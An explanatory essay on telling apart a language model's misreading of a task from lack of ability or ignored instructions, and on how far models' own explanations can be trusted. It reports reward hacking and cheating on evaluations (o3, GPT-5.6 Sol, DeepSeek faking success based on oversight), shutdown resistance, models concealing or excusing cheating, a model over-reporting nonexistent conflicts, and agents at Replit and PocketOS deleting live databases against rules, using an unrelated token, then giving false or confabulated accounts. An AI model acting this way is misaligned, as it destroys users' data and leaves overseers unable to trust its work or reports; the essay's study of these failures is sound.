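# Using explanations in natural language to diagnose and correct a language model's misreading of a task

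## What is a misreading of a task?

Large language models generate text, and increasingly operate other software, in response to instructions written in ordinary language. Sometimes a model competently does something other than what the user asked for. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a study of 20,574 real programming sessions, reports a case in which a developer asked a coding agent (a model that edits files and runs commands) to add pagination to a web page, meaning separate pages that a visitor steps through. The agent instead built a single page that keeps loading as the visitor scrolls. People often respond to such a result by asking the model why it did that, and then rewording the request or telling it what it misunderstood. They are assuming that the model's explanation correctly identifies the error and that a correction in words will fix it.

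The *intended task* is what the person giving the instruction wanted done, whether or not they said so. The *specification* is all the text given to the model to convey the task, including standing instructions, the request and any examples. A *misreading* occurs when the model acts on an interpretation of the specification that differs from the intended task. An observer infers this interpretation from the output, and the term "misreading" does not imply anything about comprehension. In the pagination case, only someone who knows what the developer wanted can recognize the misreading from the output, because the scrolling page may work perfectly well.

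### How the same request gets two readings

A model receives its specification as one continuous text. Standing instructions, which a company or user writes once for many conversations, usually come first, followed by the earlier turns of the conversation and then the newest request. Given the specification $x$ and the output so far $y_{<t}$, the model computes $\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$, the probability of each possible token (a word or piece of a word) at position $t$. A sampling procedure draws one token, and the model repeats the computation with that token added, so each token influences all the later ones.

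*A Model of Diverse Sampling from Language Models* (2026) includes a small demonstration in which a model must turn the request "what are the designs?" into a query on a database of fashion designs. The query could return the names, the whole table as stored, or a description of each design with its colours and fabrics. Three ordinary samples for the same request produced the names, then the descriptions, then the names again.

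Agreement between runs doesn't prove that a task is clear, though. The same paper includes an arithmetic problem in which a blogger writes five articles on Monday and "2/5 times more" on Tuesday. This could mean two articles or seven, but ordinary sampling mostly produces one of the interpretations. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025) explains why rerunning a prompt can serve as a check. If a model gives two readings comparable probability, both should turn up across independent samples. But if it puts nearly all its probability on one reading, it will repeat that reading whether or not it is correct.

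Text that looks irrelevant can also change the probabilities. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a technical report on a language model, describes a Russian question that translates literally as "How long do crows lay eggs for?" The developers meant it to ask how long incubation takes. With nothing before the question, the model gave the number of eggs in a clutch. With one example question in front, about the year of Pushkin's birth, it gave the breeding season, and with two short question-and-answer examples it gave the incubation time. The report gives only one answer per setting, so chance may explain some of the change.

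### Where misreadings come from

The crow question is a case of *ambiguity*, wording that permits two or more readings although its author meant one. How much an ambiguity matters depends partly on the model. *What Is a Clarification?* (2026) uses a question about *The Jungle Book* that does not specify which film, so the answer is either Sterling Holloway or Scarlett Johansson. A model with information on both films can produce both answers, but for a model with information on only one, the question has a single answer. A rewording that corrects the error in one model may therefore not help another.

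*Underspecification* is a lack of the information needed to determine which action the person wants. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (She, Liang and Kang, 2026) distinguishes it from ambiguity, which is a property of the expression. Underspecification arises between a request and its context, so the same request can be complete in one setting and incomplete in another. In the paper's example, a user tells an agent to "handle" a request. The agent could pay it, reject it, notify the user or ask for confirmation, and it pays overdue tickets. The word "handle" is not ambiguous here, and a standing instruction to pay small bills automatically would have settled which action to take without any change to the request.

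Instructions can also conflict. Suppose a company's standing instructions limit every answer to fifty words and a customer asks for each step of a long procedure. No answer satisfies both, and whoever wrote the instruction that the model doesn't follow will think the model misread it. Tang and colleagues rarely found that inconsistent instructions caused trouble (0.11% in their provisional labels) and merged them into the underspecification category. That figure may be an underestimate, since their logs sometimes lack the project files that a conversation refers to, and developers often keep standing rules in such files.

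The last source of misreading is an overlooked clause. One engineer asked an assistant to send feedback issues from 6 p.m. to 6 p.m. the next day, and had to remind it of the window because it had left out the filter. The specification was complete and clear, but part of it had no effect on the output. She and colleagues describe a starker failure of the same kind, in which a user asks an agent to request $30 from Daniel and the agent prepares to send Daniel the money. Such instructions are already clear, so rewriting them for clarity can do little.

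It is hard to tell from the outside which of these sources is responsible. Tang and colleagues attribute 44.10% of episodes of misread intent to a gap the developer left in the request. But two researchers who independently labelled a sample of 100 episodes of all kinds agreed on the cause in 65% of them and on the visible form of the failure in 79%.

### Did the author have a settled meaning?

Ambiguity, as defined above, presupposes an author who knew what they meant. Abbaschian (2026), in *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection*, takes up the case where the author did not. The paper draws on nine fields of research, from linguistics to communication engineering, and sorts misunderstandings between people, and between people and machines, into eleven mechanisms. Its criterion is

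$$d(M, \widehat{M}) \geq \tau$$

where $M$ is the meaning the speaker sought to communicate, $\widehat{M}$ the meaning the listener reconstructed, $d$ a measure of the distance between them, and $\tau$ the point at which the listener would act, commit or conclude differently. An ambiguous message that the listener happens to take as intended is no misunderstanding on this account. A divergence that nobody ever notices is one.

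Coders using Abbaschian's manual separate bad wording from an unformed wish by asking, "Did the speaker have a formed intention?" At Tenerife in 1977, the captain of a departing aircraft radioed that he was now at takeoff. He meant that the aircraft had begun its takeoff roll, but the controller understood that it was holding in position, and 583 people died in the collision that followed. The captain had a formed intention, and other words would have conveyed it. Abbaschian contrasts this with an invented manager who asks a colleague to look into the Henderson account before Friday. The colleague writes a risk analysis. The manager rejects it but cannot say what was wanted instead, then asks for a call to the client and finally for a short summary for a meeting. Rewording the first request would not have helped, because the manager had not yet decided what they wanted.

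Abbaschian calls the manager's case "Intent Underspecification", which could be confused with underspecification as She and colleagues use the term. In their sense, the text lacks information that its author may well have and could give if asked. The manager has no such information. The case also fits awkwardly under Abbaschian's own criterion, which needs an $M$ for the listener to diverge from. It seems better to say that the manager had no determinate task in mind when making the request, so there was nothing for a model to misread.

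The test is hard to apply because an analyst can't observe an intention and has to infer it from later conduct, such as heavy revision or an inability to say what was meant. People who discover what they want by looking at a first draft may sincerely report that they wanted it all along. Abbaschian presents nine worked cases as illustrations and says that validation would require independent coders, so it remains unknown how reliably people can apply the test.

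Instructions are often unclear in the settings where people now use models most heavily. Tang and colleagues note that developers rarely give a coding agent a complete specification at the start, and often change direction once they see what it produces. Written policies can also be unclear. *DRIP-R* (Borkakoty, Pohl and colleagues, 2026) uses simulated customer-service cases built around unclear passages in Amazon's returns policy, such as the clause that accepts items in "unused condition". Four models reached different resolutions on identical cases, and each model agreed with itself more often than with the others. The researchers designed the cases so that several resolutions are defensible, so a model that refuses a refund the shop would have preferred to give has not clearly misread the policy.

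### Misreading and other failures

Users complain about many things besides misreadings. Qwen, Alibaba's language model team, sorted such complaints for *The Verification Horizon* (2026), a paper on how to reward coding agents during training. The team collected 125,528 records of senior software engineers at Alibaba working with a coding assistant, and had another language model label each user message as approving, neutral or negative. Of the messages after the opening requests, 20.0% were negative, and the labelling model assigned each of these one reason.

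| Reason | What went wrong | A user's message | Share of negative messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Execution error | Right direction, faulty implementation | "The height is still not restricted" | 56.6% |
| Misunderstanding | Work in the wrong direction | "Not the button on the list, but the button text in the popup" | 21.1% |
| Omission | Part of the request is missing | The reminder about the time window | 8.9% |
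| Overaction | Work beyond the scope of the request | "Just execute the demo file, don't touch anything else" | 6.3% |
| Inefficiency | The route is too long or slow | "Option 1 is too cumbersome" | 4.9% |
| Communication | Poor format or unclear expression | "Not clear enough" | 2.1% |

The first two rows matter most for deciding what to say to a model. If the model went in the right direction but its code has a bug, explaining what the user meant adds nothing. But if it went in the wrong direction, a bug report may lead it to improve a solution to the wrong task.

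The boundaries between these categories are less firm than the percentages suggest. The labelling rules rank execution error first and misunderstanding second, so a message that reports both a bug and a misreading is labelled an execution error. The overlooked time window is labelled an omission, although it is a misreading by the definition used here. Conversely, in one of the team's examples of misunderstanding, a user points out that the company had retired a programming interface. The assistant was wrong about the software but may have read the request correctly.

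Tang and colleagues, who allowed several labels per episode, found misread intent in 26.95% of 16,118 episodes and overreach in 10.20%. They counted violations of a developer's explicit constraints separately, at 38.33%, and this category doesn't distinguish constraints the model misread from those it understood but disregarded. The two studies differ too much in method to compare closely, but both suggest that misreading accounts for a substantial minority of the failures that users object to. Neither method can detect misreadings that users never noticed or silently fixed.

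### Explanations from the model, from experiments and from people

People use the word "explanation" for four different things when they try to find out what went wrong. An *after-the-fact explanation* is the account a model gives when someone asks about an output it has already completed. The model samples this account token by token, as new output, from a text that now includes the question. A *reasoning trace*, also called a chain of thought, is text the model writes before its answer, and the answer is conditioned on it. An *ablation* is an experiment that changes the specification, for example by deleting a sentence or swapping an example, and measures how the output changes. It gives an explanation that doesn't depend on the model's own account. A *correction* is a person's statement to the model, after an error, of what it misunderstood or what the person meant.

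An explanation of a model's output can be good in two unrelated ways. Its *faithfulness* is how accurately it reports what caused the output, and its *plausibility* is how well it convinces a human reader.

The crow question shows how much an explanation's plausibility and faithfulness can differ. Suppose someone asks the model why it answered with the breeding season, and it replies that "how long do crows lay eggs for" naturally refers to a stretch of the year. Most readers would find that plausible. But the model had answered the same question with a clutch size when no example came before it. If the example changed the answer, the explanation is unfaithful because it leaves the example out. In that case, it would be more faithful for the model to reply that a question about Pushkin's date of birth came first, though that would sound absurd.

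A user who believed the plausible reply would reword the question about crows, and might get the right answer that way. But the example would still be in the specification and could affect the next question. The developers also point out that the question shared terms with an ambiguous example in the model's training data, an influence no user could have found by rereading the prompt.

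## Did the model misunderstand, lack the ability, or ignore the instruction?

A developer who asked for pagination and got a scrolling page might suspect three failures. The model may have misunderstood "pagination". It may have understood the word but lacked the knowledge or skill to build separate pages in that codebase. Or it may have understood the word and been able to build the pages, but done something easier. People usually call the third failure ignoring the instruction, though the term need not imply defiance. Here it means that the model's own text shows it had registered the instruction, that it could have followed it, and that its output went against it.

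Each failure needs a different remedy. A model that misread the instruction needs to be told what the developer meant. That doesn't help a model that lacks the ability, which needs the missing facts, a tool or a smaller task, or has to be replaced with a stronger model. A model that ignored the instruction already has that information, so the developer has to check its work, limit its permissions or remove whatever rewards the shortcut. A wrong diagnosis can lead developers to choose a safeguard that is too weak. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a post on investigating bad behaviour by AI systems, points out that a model engaged in deliberate subversion will get around a simple pattern-matching filter, so its developers would need sturdier and more expensive safeguards. But bad behaviour alone doesn't establish bad intent, because a concerning action can also come from confusion,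 as *Model Incrimination* notes.

### Five tests

Someone with access only to the model's inputs and outputs can still run several tests. None of them settles the matter alone.

| Test | What a result suggests | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Have the model restate the task | A wrong restatement points to a misreading | A correct restatement doesn't show that the instruction influenced the output |
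| Supply the missing knowledge | Success points to a lack of knowledge | The added text may also have narrowed the reading, and failure may mean it held the wrong facts |
| Resample | A mixture of right and wrong outputs shows that the model can produce the right one | The same error every time fits all three failures |
| Reword the instruction | If the error disappears, a misreading is likely | The new wording may be more forceful as well as clearer |
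| Ask whether the action fits the user's intention | "No" counts against a misreading | The model may not have made that judgement when it acted |

The agent prepared to send Daniel money instead of requesting it. If it restates the task as sending money, the user has found a misreading. If it correctly restates the task as requesting money, the user should look at how it fills in the payment form.

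### Missing knowledge and wavering answers

Alkiek, Jurgens and Vydiswaran (2026), in *Instruction Retrieval at Inference Time for Small Language Models*, combined resampling with added knowledge to sort the errors of models small enough to run on a laptop. The models answered multiple-choice questions in mathematics and from medical board and professional law exams. The researchers drew five answers to each question and called the question "always wrong" if none was correct, "rarely right" if one or two were, and "usually right" if three or four were.

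One question described a patient with ulcerative colitis and signs of toxic megacolon, a dangerous swelling of the colon. Every model chose a colonoscopy or a CT scan on every attempt, although the correct next step was a plain X-ray. The researchers hypothesized that a model that always fails in this way lacks a fact, while a model that sometimes succeeds has the knowledge it needs but chooses inconsistently between the options.

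To test this, the researchers took the questions that four of the models had got wrong and tried six interventions. Two of these, switching on the model's thinking mode and taking a majority vote over three samples, added no information. The other four supplied guidance that GPT-5, a much larger model, had written for similar questions. The model received either background knowledge, a procedure, a list of common mistakes, or all three together. The researchers counted a question as fixed if three fresh answers were all correct. Some questions come right on a second attempt anyway, so they subtracted the share that three fresh samples fixed without any intervention.

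Background knowledge fixed 20% of the always-wrong medical questions. The thinking mode and the majority vote each fixed less than 7% of always-wrong questions in every subject. In law, background knowledge fixed about a tenth of the always-wrong questions, but on the rarely-right ones the list of common mistakes fixed 19% and background knowledge only 14%. Law questions often require telling apart options that differ in one condition, so a model can know the rule and still choose the wrong option. In mathematics, thinking longer fixed as many rarely-right questions as background knowledge did.

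This supports the distinction between missing knowledge and wavering, but less firmly than the labels suggest. Most always-wrong questions stayed wrong under every intervention. For some of these, the retrieved guidance may have lacked the deciding fact, but the models may also have failed for another reason. The study did not test misreadings, and multiple-choice exam questions leave little doubt about the task. A model with a fixed misreading would also be wrong five times out of five, so resampling can't separate a misreading from missing knowledge. Adding facts while leaving the request unchanged comes closer to separating them.

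Ability is even harder to judge when a model takes a shortcut, because the run doesn't show whether it could have done the work properly. METR (2026), an organization that measures what AI systems can do, had this problem with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The model cheated on METR's software tasks more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR tried to estimate how long a task can take a human before the model's success rate falls to 50%. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. Discarding the runs with cheating gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR considered none of these a robust measurement.

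### Registering an instruction without following it

Restating the task tests whether the model can recover the instruction. Kariyappa and Suh (2026), in *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks*, examined how often a model recovers an instruction and then breaks it. They studied conflicts between instructions of different rank. In their ordering, a company's standing instructions (the system prompt) outrank the user's request, which outranks earlier conversation, which outranks text that a tool returns. If $\mathcal{I}(C)$ is the set of all instructions in a context $C$, and $\ell_i$ is the rank of instruction $i$, the model should follow the active set

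$$\mathcal{A}(C) = \mathcal{I}(C) \setminus \{\, i \in \mathcal{I}(C) \mid \exists j \in \mathcal{I}(C),\ \ell_j \succ \ell_i,\ j \text{ conflicts with } i \,\}$$

In words, the model should drop every instruction that conflicts with a higher-ranking one and follow the rest.

A response can go wrong at three stages. In an *identification failure*, the model's reasoning trace omits or misstates an instruction that applies. In a *resolution failure*, the trace includes the relevant instructions, but the model prioritizes the wrong one. In a *realization failure*, the model reaches the right decision in the trace but violates it in the final response. Identification and resolution failures count as misreadings here because the model acts on a wrong account of what the specification requires.

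Kariyappa and Suh placed a standing instruction at the start of a conversation and a conflicting user request at the end, with zero, four or eight harmless exchanges in between. They used 541 conflicts over formatting rules, such as word counts and forbidden words, and 1,860 over safety rules, such as keeping a code secret. A program checked each response, and a language model then read the reasoning trace of each failed response and assigned the failure to a stage.

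The main cause of failure depended on the model, the kind of rule and the length of the conversation. On formatting rules with no exchanges in between, most failures by Alibaba's Qwen3.6-35B-A3B were resolution failures. As the conversation grew, its traces increasingly omitted the standing instruction. Google's Gemma-4-31B-IT shifted the same way, though it failed less often. On safety rules, most failures by Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 were realization failures.

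In one of these safety conflicts, the standing instructions defined a secret access code and told the model never to include it in a response. The user asked for pseudocode describing the instructions. In its trace, the model noted that the response must not contain the access code, but then included it in the pseudocode. This looks more like a slip in execution than a choice to disobey, though the category of realization failure covers both.

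The diagnosis is somewhat imprecise. Kariyappa and Suh treat the trace as fallible evidence of the computation. They also define an overlooked conflict as a resolution failure but score it as an identification failure, so the distinction between those two stages is less exact than the distinction between either of them and realization.

The repair builds on a smaller experiment in which Gemma's standing instructions told it to respond only in English, and the user later asked for a response in French. Gemma kept to English 61.7% of the time when one exchange separated the instructions from the request, and never when eight did. But when the researchers asked Gemma directly whether the request conflicted with its instructions, or whether its response had violated them, it answered with near-perfect accuracy at every conversation length.

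Kariyappa and Suh therefore had models run this focused check on themselves in two versions. An input check runs alongside the main response and tests only whether the newest message conflicts with a higher-ranking instruction. If it does, the system discards the response and starts again with a warning. An output check runs on a completed draft, and the model rewrites the draft if the check finds violations. Only the output check can catch a realization failure. It cut violations of formatting rules by 81–99% across Gemma, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3. It also raised Gemma's median response time by 48%, compared with 17% for the input check.

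A general reminder to follow the hierarchy also reduced formatting violations sharply, but it sometimes made Claude Sonnet 4.6 worse on safety rules. On harmless requests from the safety set, the output check led Claude to report a nonexistent conflict 20.8% of the time, while Gemma and GPT-5.3 never did.

The checks were less effective against an attacker who kept revising the request. The input check cut successful attacks on GPT-5.3 by 45%, and it had correctly flagged a conflict in almost all the attacks that still succeeded. In those cases the system had warned the model, which broke the rule anyway, so a clearer explanation of the conflict probably wouldn't have helped much.

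### When rewording works and when it doesn't

Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* describes a case where rewording the prompt worked. Other researchers had reported that models sometimes resisted being shut down in a test environment, which might suggest a drive for self-preservation. The DeepMind team read Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning and found that the model was trying to finish what it took to be its primary goal. When they stated in the prompt that allowing shutdown took priority, the model stopped resisting.

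This fits a misreading of which instruction mattered more, but doesn't prove it. A statement of priority is also a stronger command, and a model that disregards a weak instruction might obey a strong one. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, a study of thirteen models, found that resistance varied with how clear and strong the instruction was, and with whether it was in the system prompt or the user's message. Moving an instruction doesn't change what it asks for, so a rewording that works may do more than make the meaning clearer.

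METR's 2025 study of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, found the opposite pattern. In one of METR's research engineering tasks, the model must make a training script run faster while keeping the resulting weights (the numbers that training produces) almost unchanged. A model can cheat by copying the reference weights and skipping the training. o3 cheated in nearly every run. METR then tested four added instructions, with 20 runs each, and they did little to stop the cheating.

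*Reproducing METR's RE-Bench reward hacking results*, a one-week project by a software engineer, reran the task to test whether o3 had not understood it.

| Change to the prompt | Result |
|---|---|
| None | Cheating in 10 of 10 runs |
| A sentence saying that the model can't just copy the reference and must train its own | No improvement |
| The whole prompt rewritten for clarity, with copying forbidden | No improvement |
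| "Any attempt on cheating will result in disqualification" | Cheating in 3 of 10 runs |
| The task presented as a casual request from a colleague | Cheating returned |

The sentence about copying had no effect on cheating, even though it removed any doubt about the one point that mattered. Cheating fell from 10 runs in 10 to 3 in 10 with the threat of disqualification, which added no information about the task. A drop this large is unlikely to be chance (about 3 in 1,000 by Fisher's exact test). These results are hard to reconcile with a misreading and suggest that o3 could attempt the task honestly but usually didn't. However, the experiment was small and covered only one task, and a language model that the engineer had checked on only a few examples decided which runs were cheating.

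### Asking whether the action fits the user's intention

After o3 had produced a plan to cheat, METR also asked it ten times whether the plan fitted the user's intention, and it answered no every time. On other tasks, it reliably answered that its actions did fit, so it doesn't just answer no whenever it is asked. Showing that its answers are accurate would still require comparing them with an independent judgement of each action, which METR could not always make. On one task, METR could not tell whether o3 had forgotten an instruction or knowingly violated it.

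*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes tests of recent models, which had to find a hidden string in a simulated computer system without leaving a defined scope or breaking set rules. Every model AISI examined tried to cheat in some runs, for example by searching the internet for solutions or attacking a system that wasn't the target. AISI then asked the models about their behaviour and whether they had done anything suspicious. METR's 2026 report on GPT-5.6 Sol contains no comparable question.

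The models didn't consistently admit to the cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. They often acknowledged the action but said the rules allowed it. GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview each called what they had done acceptable in one case and unacceptable in another. The clear result from o3 evidently doesn't hold for newer models in general, although AISI's question was more accusatory than METR's and the tasks were different.

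AISI suggests that some of the answers calling the cheating acceptable may come from a genuine misunderstanding. A model could also give such an answer to cover up what it did, and METR lists concealing misbehaviour among the tendencies it noted in GPT-5.6 Sol. An answer that the cheating was allowed is therefore weak evidence that the model misread the task.

Evaluators who only want a valid score don't need to know whether the model misunderstood the instruction, couldn't follow it, or ignored it. NIST, the US standards agency, defines cheating in evaluations by the evaluator's intent and doesn't try to determine what the model understood. But a developer choosing a remedy has to determine which of the three happened, or at least guess.

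### Does a later disavowal show what the model understood when it acted?

The ten answers from o3 may show only what it says when questioned, because the question may prompt a judgement that played no part in the plan. The experiment with English and French makes this a serious concern. After eight exchanges, Gemma broke the English-only rule every time, yet it recognized the violation almost every time when asked. A disavowal can be accurate even if the model checked only because it was asked.

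The objection limits what METR's result shows but doesn't make it worthless. If o3 can judge correctly that a plan goes against the user's wishes, it already has the information it needs to do so, and explaining the task again is unlikely to help much. But we can't tell from the ten answers whether o3 made this judgement and cheated anyway, or would have made it only if asked. A prompt to check the plan against the user's wishes might be enough in the second case but useless in the first.

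Evidence of what a model understood when it acted has to come from that time. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), which studies cheating in games, includes reasoning traces in which models state the rules and dismiss legitimate alternatives before they cheat. It also finds that a model that has cheated once almost always cheats again in the same run, which the paper takes as a sign of deliberate exploitation. The traces are better evidence because, although repetition makes an accident unlikely, a model that kept misreading the rules would also repeat the behavior.

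Researchers can also keep the instruction fixed and change the circumstances. *Why do models task game* reports that DeepSeek v4 Pro's tendency to fake success on a task depended on its beliefs about oversight, the grader's capability and whether partial success would earn points. If a model responds to the same instruction differently depending on who is checking, misreading can't be the whole explanation. The post doesn't claim that such beliefs account for most faked success.

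One run from that post shows that the three failures can be hard to separate even when the full reasoning is available. The task was to make a chart-drawing program respond in under 150 milliseconds. If the model failed, it was to undo its changes and leave the work marked as a draft. Early on, the model wrote that the intent was to keep the charts looking the same. It twice undid changes that altered them, and it noticed that the automatic checks wouldn't catch an altered chart. Its honest attempt took 224 milliseconds. It then reasoned that the instructions "don't explicitly say the output must match", and submitted a version that took 143 milliseconds but whose output was only a 7.7% match to the original.

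In only 2 of 77 runs, the model began with the right reading, couldn't meet the target, and ended with a reading that permitted the change it had made. If someone had asked it afterwards whether the change was allowed, it could have said yes and quoted the task's wording, and the last part of its reasoning would have supported that answer.

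## What happens when a model is asked why it did something?

When a user asks a model why it made a mistake, the software adds the question to the end of the conversation's transcript. The model then generates a reply by the same procedure that produced the mistake, with no separate component to look up what happened.

Let $x$ be the specification, $r$ the reasoning trace if the model wrote one, $y$ the output and $q$ the question about it. The model drew the output from $\pi(y \mid x, r)$, and it draws the explanation $e$ from

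$$\pi(e \mid x, r, y, q)$$

A faithful explanation would describe how the model got from $x$ and $r$ to $y$. But when the model is asked for an explanation, its context also includes $y$ and the question, and a reply can be consistent with all of that text without describing how the model produced $y$.

### What the answer can draw on

The model can reread the transcript. The agent that prepared to send Daniel $30 could quote the word "request" from the user's message and the payment details it had entered. Such statements are easy to check, and the model will often get them right. But the transcript shows only the order of events, not which instructions affected the output.

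The model also has general knowledge of why such errors happen. Its training text contains many bug reports, apologies and accident investigations in which people blame haste, unclear wording or a missed check. The model can give one of these as its own reason, and because these causes are common, it will sometimes be right.

People explain themselves in a similar way. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described a study, presented as a consumer survey, in which shoppers picked the best of four identical pairs of stockings. Shoppers chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most. None gave position as a reason, and when the researchers suggested it, nearly all denied that it had mattered. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people explain their choices using shared theories about what usually causes a choice, rather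 than a memory of the process. In other experiments they reported, people given only a description of the situation named much the same causes as the participants.

Each shopper saw the stockings once, in one arrangement, but the effect of position shows up only across many choices. Similarly, a model explaining itself has a transcript of a single run, but the effect of the Pushkin example on the crow question shows up only when someone compares runs with and without the example.

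The question can supply part of the answer. "Why did you ignore the time window?" assumes that the model ignored it, and a reply that accepts this is a natural continuation. The rest of the transcript can also contain hints. Szeider (2026), in *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance*, tested whether such wording changes what models report about themselves when their situation stays the same.

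Four models (GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4) had to submit data to a system that rejected every submission for a new reason. With each action, the model had to describe its current state in a few words and rate how unpleasant it was from 1 to 7. In one condition, the model could also use a tool described as clearing accumulated strain and returning its processing to a neutral baseline. The tool only returned a message that the reset was complete. In the control condition, the extra tool reported that the system was running normally.

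After a model used the supposed reset, its rating fell by 1.17 points on average, although no run succeeded at the task. In one example, Opus 4.5 went from "frustrated" and a rating of 5 to "cautiously optimistic" and a rating of 3. Opus 4.5's ratings didn't change after it used the neutral tool. GPT-5.1's ratings fell least, by 0.38 points, and it was the only model whose difference from the neutral tool could easily be chance. When Szeider kept the soothing description but made the tool's reply neutral, ratings still fell by 1.29 points on average, so the description was enough to produce the effect.

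The models were rating strain, not progress, so a lower rating isn't necessarily false. Szeider compares the reset to a placebo, which can reduce a patient's pain. The experiment can't rule out that the description changed something in the model's processing, which the model then reported correctly. In another condition, the models were instructed to rate only whether their submissions were succeeding and to treat talk of strain as cosmetic. Opus 4.5 stopped using the reset altogether, but the ratings of Gemini and Grok still fell after it. Their lower ratings are harder to reconcile with accurate reporting, though the study had no neutral tool with the same instruction for comparison.

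The study collected these ratings during the work and didn't collect reasons afterwards. But a model explaining a mistake afterwards has at least as much text in its context that could suggest an answer, including the user's reaction to the mistake.

### What remains of the earlier computation

The model may be able to use more than the text of the conversation. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which process each token through a stack of layers. Each layer computes vectors (lists of numbers) for the token, and the model can use these vectors when it processes later tokens. The software usually stores them during a conversation to save time. So if a coding agent represented "pagination" as endless scrolling while it wrote the page, some of that information may still be available when the developer asks about the page.

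The model doesn't pass on the final probabilities from which the sampling procedure drew each token, although the stored vectors may contain much of the same information. It also has no record of the random draw, so in the fashion database example, a model that returned the names of the designs has no information showing that chance decided. The question of *privileged access* is whether models use the information that they do pass on, and answering it takes experiments.

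If the same model receives the identical transcript in a new session, it computes the same vectors again, apart from small rounding differences, so starting over doesn't necessarily lose anything. But users who open a new conversation usually paste in only the output, or the output and the request. The new instance then has to explain the text without much of what led to it, relying more on general knowledge. Asking a different model about the full transcript can also help. If it gives the same explanation, the first model's explanation could have come from the text alone.

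Without the reasoning trace, the model draws its explanation from $\pi(e \mid x, y, q)$, and its vectors for the output differ from the ones it had when it wrote that output. In the chart-drawing task, the model still had the instructions and the altered program in its context, but not the sentence in which its reading of the instructions changed.

When a user asks a model about an earlier step, the model may no longer have its reasoning from that step. In *Understanding the context window*, an older documentation page, Anthropic told developers that its interface automatically removed earlier reasoning, so the model didn't see it in later turns. The default now depends on the model, and Opus models from 4.5 onwards keep all earlier reasoning. Anthropic's support pages explain that developers send the reasoning back in encrypted form with each exchange. For some accounts and models, the interface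 returns an error if the developer has edited the text before a piece of reasoning. Removing that reasoning avoids the error, but then the model won't see it.

Switching models can have the same effect. According to Anthropic's *Release notes*, a conversation that moves to Claude Fable 5.2 keeps other models' reasoning, but one that moves from Fable 5.2 to another model loses Fable 5.2's reasoning. If a user switches models after an error and then asks what went wrong, the new model may not have seen the reasoning that led to the error.

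The user may not see the reasoning either. On Claude 5 and later models, Anthropic hides the reasoning text by default, though developers can request a summary. A user can then receive an explanation that refers to earlier reasoning without being able to compare the two.

### Replit's agent and the rollback

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was testing a coding agent from Replit when it deleted a live database during a freeze on all changes. Fortune (2025) reported that the deletion wiped out data for more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies.

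Lemkin asked the agent about the damage. According to a report in the AI Incident Database, he posted on 19 July that the agent had called a rollback impossible and claimed to have destroyed every version of the database. He tried the rollback anyway, and it worked. He could also have checked the agent's answer without touching the database, because it was a claim about Replit's software. The Stack quotes a description of the rollback function that includes database changes.

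The agent also gave a reason for the deletion, writing in one reply that it had "panicked instead of thinking", as Tom's Hardware reported. According to Fortune, the supposed panic was a response to empty queries. A log could confirm that queries came back empty shortly before the deletion, but not that the agent panicked. Panic is a familiar cause of human error, so it is an easy explanation for a model to produce. When Lemkin asked for a severity score on a 100-point scale, the agent gave itself 95, and it's unclear what measurement that number could be based on.

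Lemkin told Fortune that he would now challenge such an answer instead of relying on it. He thought the agent had either made up its false claim about the rollback or not known about the recovery options. Both are possible, and the answer would have looked the same in either case.

### What the PocketOS agent could and couldn't know

On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. The agent, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in the coding tool Cursor, was working in a staging environment, a test version of the software that customers don't use. When it encountered a mismatch in login credentials, it deleted a storage volume at the cloud provider Railway that held the database and its backups. Railway later told Live Science, for its report *'I violated every principle I was given'*, that it had restored the data.

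Jer Crane, the founder, asked the agent why it had done this and published its reply in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. The reply, which he calls a confession, mixes statements that records could confirm with claims about why the agent acted.

| The agent's statement | Kind of claim | What could confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody had asked it to delete anything | Event | The conversation |
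| Its rules forbade destructive git commands unless the user requested them | Rule | The standing instructions |
| It didn't check whether other environments shared the volume | Event | A complete log of its actions |
| It didn't read Railway's documentation first | Event | The same log |
| It deleted the volume to "fix" the credential mismatch | Cause | A log shows that the mismatch came first, but only reasoning from that time could show the purpose |
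| It guessed that the deletion would affect only staging | Cause | Reasoning written before the deletion, if there was any |
| It didn't understand what it was doing | Cause | No log could settle this |

Crane confirms the part about the rules, which he says is consistent with Cursor's documented instructions and the project's own. He quotes the deletion command but no reasoning from before it. There may not have been any, since Anthropic leaves reasoning off by default on Opus 4.6.

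The claim that the agent guessed is therefore open to doubt. To guess that a deletion will affect only staging, an agent has to consider what the deletion will affect. This agent may never have done so, and the log of its actions would look the same either way. It may also have taken the word "guess" from its instructions. Its reply begins by quoting "NEVER F*CKING GUESS!", which Gizmodo's *Claude-Powered Agent Apparently Deletes Company Database, Debases Itself Further in Confession* says was apparently one of the agent's rules. A model that has that rule in its transcript when it explains a failure is likely to call the failure a guess, whatever caused it.

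The rule about destructive commands concerns git, a tool for tracking versions of code, and deleting a Railway volume isn't a git command. The agent argued that the rule still applied because the deletion was far worse than the git commands it names. That is a sensible reading of the rule's purpose, but the agent gave it only after the deletion. Crane concludes that the agent ignored its safety rules, but the evidence also fits the agent having misread the rule as covering only git. In that case, a more general wording might have helped.

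The reply also leaves out how the agent was able to delete the database. Crane reports that the agent went looking for an access token (a digital key that lets one program use another) and found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains, without knowing that it also allowed deletions. The deletion command used this token, but the agent's list of its own failings doesn't mention it.

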